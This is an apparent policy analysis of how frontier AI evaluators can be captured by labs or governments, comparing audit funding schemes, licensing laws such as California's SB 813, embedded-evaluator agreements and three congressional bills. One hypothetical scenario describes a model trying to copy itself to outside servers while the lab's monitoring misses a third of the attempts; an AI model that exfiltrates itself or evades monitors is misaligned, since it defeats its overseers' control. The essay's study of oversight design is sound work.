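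Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, complained to Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and leave out how often models introduce software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary. He sells a competing service, but agencies that buy AI systems do need to know these things. Evaluators could answer this complaint by adding tests, though that would not change their social circle.

### Credible to scientists, unacceptable to officials

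Cash and colleagues distinguish credibility from legitimacy, which explains why good work may not settle the dispute. Transformer calls Burns highly respected. The reported objection was to where he had worked, not to his competence, so better test results could not have saved his job.

Suppose METR finds that a new model can break into a power company's control systems, and two other laboratories repeat the test and get the same result. The finding is now technically credible, but an official who sees METR as part of Anthropic's camp might accept it and still suspect that METR chose the test and timed its publication to help a bill through Congress. A fourth successful test would not remove that doubt, because it is about how the test was chosen and when it was published. OTA dealt with such doubts by letting both parties approve the question before anyone knew the answer.

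Officials can also withhold their trust for bad reasons. A government might accept only evaluators who tell it what it wants to hear, and an evaluator that complied would gain influence but become less useful. Conversely, if the White House picked a friendly contractor with little experience of frontier models, officials would regard its reports as legitimate, but lab scientists and foreign governments would ignore them.

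Changing an evaluator's work to suit the current government is a risky survival strategy because governments change their minds. The Trump administration first promoted innovation without guardrails, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements of May 2026 as a sharp change. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios' *AI+ Government* that the loss of talented staff and the administration's willingness to follow the president's shifting views could leave a gap between its policies and what it carries out. If an evaluator had dropped its work on loss of control of AI in 2025, when the subject was out of favor in Washington, it would have had little to offer the Super Intelligence Force when it commissioned a report on that risk in October 2026.

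## Which rules would make an evaluator harder to capture?

The most useful rule would probably stop a lab from choosing its own evaluator. Most proposals would give that choice to a government or to a new body that a government would create. An evaluator that no longer has to please the lab may then feel pressure to please officials.

### Audits that labs still buy

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors use a lab's non-public information to check its safety claims and practices. Many of the coauthors work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other groups that could do such audits. They know the problems firsthand, but they also stand to benefit from more demand for audits.

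Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor had to take the company's word. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, which Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced labs to reach soon, auditors see more and examine risks across the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would affect the result. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

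These labels would stop a lab from presenting a narrow test as proof that its model is safe overall. They would not make the auditor less dependent on the lab, and higher levels require deeper access, which gives the lab more access it could withdraw.

Technology could reduce how much an evaluator has to trust the company it tests. An evaluator that tests a model through the company's ordinary service normally reveals its questions to the company, which could then train the model to answer them. In August 2026, Brundage's organization, AVERI, tested Google's Gemini with prompts that Google could not see, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Special hardware and checked code kept each side's secrets from the other, but the evaluators still had to trust Google for part of the process.

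Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their independence by disclosing financial ties and using standard contracts, which would keep labs from shopping for lenient terms. People who move between labs and auditors would have to observe a cooling-off period. Labs could still pay their auditors, but Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds limits on share ownership and side business. Anyone who owns shares in a company, or whose immediate family does, could not work on its evaluation. Evaluators also could not sell advice or repairs to a company they evaluate. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it, so a harsh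 audit could have cost Andersen more than the audit fee. A similar rule would prevent Apollo Research from selling its monitoring software to a lab it evaluates.

Someone has to enforce these rules. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. But job moves have caused trouble at the PCAOB too. Around 2015 the accounting firm KPMG began hiring PCAOB staff, some of whom helped it secretly learn which of its audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

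### Companies pay but do not choose

Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies keep funding evaluations but no longer choose their evaluators. A law would make the companies pay into a common fund. One body would decide which organizations qualify as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and a separately governed fund administrator would choose and pay an IVO for each job.

IVOs would bid by submitting an evaluation plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. If several IVOs qualified, the administrator could rotate the work among them. A company could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict or lacked expertise, but could not pick the replacement. The administrator would pay the IVO as it reached agreed milestones, regardless of what it found, which removes a reason to exaggerate danger.

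Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original IVO could veto. The scheme therefore shares most elements of the Gujarat reform, which sharply reduced false pollution reports.

The most original part of Kalkar and colleagues' proposal is that the IVO would list every question it could not answer for lack of evidence, and "insufficient evidence" would count as a valid finding. Today, a lab that withholds its logs can hope for a report that mentions no problem. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. But a lab that is allowed to release its model anyway might prefer an embarrassing finding of insufficient evidence to handing over its logs.

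With the fund, an IVO would no longer depend on any single lab for income. But every IVO would depend on the administrator, and the industry could still press for lower fees or weaker rules. Kalkar and colleagues cite the fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 to help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reviews of new medicines. Congress has to renew those fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry beforehand. This gives drug companies some influence as a group that no single company has over its own review.

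A voluntary fund offers even weaker protection. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Separate trustees must consent before anyone ends a board member's contract, so Meta cannot dismiss a critic on its own. But the trust needs more money from time to time, and only Meta supplies it.

Kalkar and colleagues also want lawmakers, rather than IVOs, to decide which risks need evaluation. They worry that evaluators and lab staff share friends and ideas about AI, and that catastrophic risks crowd out everyday harms. Letting lawmakers decide would limit the influence of donors who fund only work on the dangers they fear, but it would also let a government leave out dangers it finds awkward.

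### California's licensed verifiers

California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets the state's Government Operations Agency recognize organizations as IVOs if they show expertise, independence and documented methods. No company has to use an IVO. Kalkar and colleagues report that would-be IVOs must be recognized by 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

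The nonprofit Fathom championed SB 813 and has promoted the IVO model elsewhere. An early version of the bill, from 2025, would have given certified companies a defense against some lawsuits over harm their AI caused, which was a strong reason to take part. Connecticut will approve up to five IVOs in a pilot program. Its incentive is milder, since companies that pass can only use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

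An Illinois law requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits from 2028 by people who are competent and financially independent of frontier companies. The law does not name a body to approve the auditors. It is also hard to see how an auditor paid by a lab could be financially independent of it, unless the fee is a small part of the auditor's income.

The theory behind licensed verifiers predates all these laws. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators, which would compete for AI companies' business. Competition was supposed to produce better and cheaper methods than a government could develop.

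Critics object that verifiers would compete for labs' business by being lenient. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this applies to any system in which labs choose and pay their verifiers, and they point to the banks that took their mortgage securities from one rating agency to another until they got the top grade.

Shopping among verifiers can work even if every verifier is honest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of five verifiers independently has a 20% chance of missing it. A lab that can try all five in private and publish only the best report has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵). A public register of every evaluation a lab starts, including the ones it abandons, would make this much harder.

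Supporters of licensing can reply that the state would revoke a lenient verifier's license. That should work where failures are frequent and visible, as when an AI tool keeps rejecting qualified job applicants. It would work badly for rare catastrophes, because ten years could pass without one under either a lenient or a strict verifier.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest a partial answer from forensic science, where laboratories sometimes include simulated cases in an analyst's ordinary work. A licensing agency could similarly plant a known flaw in a test system and see which verifiers report it. If the verifiers couldn't tell the system was fake, this would show whether they can find flaws and are willing to report them.

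### Evaluators inside the labs

Dario Amodei's September proposal would give outside evaluators employee-like access, but it did not address who chooses them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and others supported him. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes such evaluators as the first step in the lab leaders' plan to pace AI development. Apollo Research proposes that evaluators test developers' specific safety claims and publish whether they hold up. It warns that the arrangement may achieve little if labs ignore the findings when making decisions.

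The AI Evaluator Forum published its conditions for this kind of work on September 18. More than 100 people signed its open letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the heads of several evaluators. The signatories want each lab to take in several evaluators, who could say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the lab's staff. Evaluators would have full editorial control and could speak directly to the lab's board. The signatories also ask for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

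The letter rules out payment that depends on the findings, but not all payment by labs. It also says evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab. That seems to exclude Accenture, which Anthropic announced as an embedded evaluator on the same day. In December 2025 the two companies had set up a joint business group to help Accenture's clients use Claude.

The signatories' demands on redactions are weaker than they seem. They want a time limit on the redaction process, and would let labs remove material only to protect certain interests, including security and intellectual property. Anthropic could probably have defended most of its cuts to METR's November assessment on those grounds. The letter also gives no one the power to enforce its conditions. Bak-Coleman makes a similar complaint about the forum's earlier standard, AEF-1, which he says cannot stop a lab from using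 future access to influence a current evaluation.

OpenAI's first agreements with assessors show that a lab can deliver less than it voluntarily promised. On September 12 Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but finds that the access falls short of Altman's pledge. Nobody could enforce the pledge, and OpenAI did not mention it, saying instead that it was meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which were weaker.

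Anthropic has also privately circulated a draft bill that would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and examine labs periodically, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report certain imminent dangers. Labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That would forbid a bonus for a favorable report, but a lab could still decline to rehire an evaluator.

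Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim argues that this might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

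### Three bills in Congress

Pressure for mandatory oversight has grown since September, when ARI (2026) and allies ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies urged Senate leaders to require independent audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress as of early December. Each proposal would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

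The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the labs to test models before the labs used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. Two Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, released its outline on November 19. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) includes civil penalties for violations by companies. The commerce secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months.

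Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require labs to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model, and IVOs would evaluate the models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on IVOs but sets no binding federal safety standards. The original July version would have required IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department to assess the largest developers every six months.

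The table shows who would control the evaluators under these bills and the main alternatives. Who chooses and pays the IVOs matters a great deal for capture, but Hashim and colleagues do not report this for MONITOR or FRONTIER.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Apparently the lab | The lab or the evaluator's donors | The lab |
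| Anthropic's draft bill | Apparently the lab, from a federal register | The lab may pay | The lab, by not renewing |
| Pooled fund (Kalkar and colleagues) | The fund administrator | AI companies, through compulsory fees | The administrator, or the body that approves IVOs |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Presumably the government | The government |
| MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act | An approved IVO does the work; who picks it is unclear | Unclear | Probably the government, by withdrawing approval; the lab's power is unclear |

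If labs pick from a list of approved IVOs, the two IVO bills would reproduce the main weakness of the audits in Gujarat before the reform. A licensing agency could exclude the worst IVOs, but labs would still prefer the most agreeable of the rest.

Congress may not decide soon, and any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3 has to start again. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, so most labs will probably have chosen their auditors before any law sets rules for choosing them.

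### One critical finding under three systems

Suppose a lab plans to release a model in ten days, and an evaluator has just found that the lab's monitoring software misses a third of the model's attempts to copy itself to outside servers. The outcome depends on what each party can threaten to do.

| System | The lab can | The evaluator can | Officials or administrators can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | End access, refuse data, redact, or hire someone else next time | Publish what its contract allows, or leave publicly | Threaten new laws, or cut the evaluator's government contracts |
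| Pooled fee, random assignment | Withhold evidence, allege a conflict, or lobby against the fund | Report "insufficient evidence" or request a repeat test | Stop giving the evaluator work |
| Legal right of access | Sue, stall, or complain to ministers | Demand documents and report a refusal as a violation | Revoke the evaluator's license, suppress its report, or use the report against the lab |

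The earlier example of an evaluator deciding whether to publish gives rough numbers for this. The evaluator published only if its expected loss from retaliation was below 2, a threshold made up of 1 for reputation and 1 for the risk of exposure. Under voluntary access, the expected loss was 2.7, so it stayed silent.

Now suppose all the evaluator's work comes from a pooled fund and is worth 30. The lab can't take this work away, and the evaluator sees only a 5% chance that the administrator will hold a critical report against it. The expected loss is 1.5, so the evaluator publishes. But because all its income comes from one source, it would stay silent if it thought that chance was above about 7%, whereas under voluntary access it could tolerate a 22% chance of retaliation.

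Repeat tests would help. If the administrator repeated one evaluation in five, and a repeat always revealed the flaw, the probability of exposure would rise from 20% to 36%. The evaluator would then publish unless it thought it had more than about a 9% chance of losing its work.

Suppose the evaluator has a legal right of access but needs a government license, also worth 30. Ministers want to use the new model in public services, and the evaluator sees a 10% chance that they will find a reason to revoke its license if it publishes. Publishing therefore carries an expected loss of 3, so the evaluator stays silent even though the lab can no longer deny it access.

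The result changes if the law also takes away the license of any evaluator caught hiding a finding. An exposed evaluator then loses 35 instead of 5, so at the original 20% chance of exposure, its expected loss from staying silent is 7. Publishing also gains it 1 in reputation, so it will publish unless it sees more than a 27% chance of losing its license for doing so. Officials could therefore use the power to revoke licenses against honest evaluators as well as dishonest ones. A law could limit this misuse by listing the grounds for revocation and letting evaluators appeal to a court.

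In all three systems, the lab may only need to stall for ten days. A lawsuit over documents could easily last longer, and the model would be public before it was decided. Under the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release, a lab that stalled would delay its own launch. The requirement would also give force to a finding of "insufficient evidence". American drug makers have faced similar pressure since 1938, when the law first made them show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

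### What stricter rules would cost

The most serious objection to legal mandates is that they would give governments more leverage over evaluators and labs. The SAFE AI Act would put its evaluators under the department whose testing center had to stop publishing reports in June. It would also let the commerce secretary halt models, and the secretary serves in the administration that forced two Anthropic models off the market that month. Even if the tests were honest, a president could act on a flaw in one company's model and ignore a similar flaw in another's.

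Kalkar and colleagues would divide the powers so that lawmakers define the risks, another body approves evaluators, and regulators or courts decide what to do about the findings. They add that the approving body could sit outside government, which might protect it from political changes and low public salaries.

The PCAOB's history suggests that such protection has limits. The PCAOB is legally a private nonprofit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it and appoints its members. The commission removed the PCAOB's chairman in 2021, a few months after President Biden took office, and another PCAOB chair resigned at the commission's request in 2025, a few months after President Trump returned to office.

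Strict conflict rules would also shrink an already small pool of experts. A cooling-off period for people leaving labs would exclude many of those who best understand how labs work. A cooling-off period for people leaving evaluators could do more damage over time, because a young researcher might refuse a job at METR if they couldn't join a lab for two years after leaving. Evaluators could pay departing staff during the wait, but they would need more money.

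Narrower rules would exclude fewer qualified people. A former OpenAI employee could stay off assessments of OpenAI but still work on Google's models. Kalkar and colleagues also propose using part of their fund to train new evaluators, and bringing in specialists from the fields where people use AI. A hospital safety expert may know nobody at Anthropic, but would need to be taught how to test a frontier model.

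Frequent rotation also has a drawback, because new evaluators take time to learn how a lab works. In accounting, Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent company accounts were more likely during an auditor's first three years with a client, and found no sign that fraud became more likely after many years. Companies in trouble may change auditors more often, which could explain part of the pattern. Still, the finding is a reason not to replace evaluators soon after they have learned how a lab works.

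The problem is worse in AI because the work changes so quickly. Leading labs release a new model about every two months, and METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If a fund administrator assigned a new evaluator at random for each model, the next model could arrive before the evaluator had finished with the last one. Random assignments of a year or two would be more practical. Alternatively, an evaluator could stay longer while its lead staff changed. American law already requires this for company audits. The lead partner must step aside after five years, but the firm keeps its records and the rest of its team.
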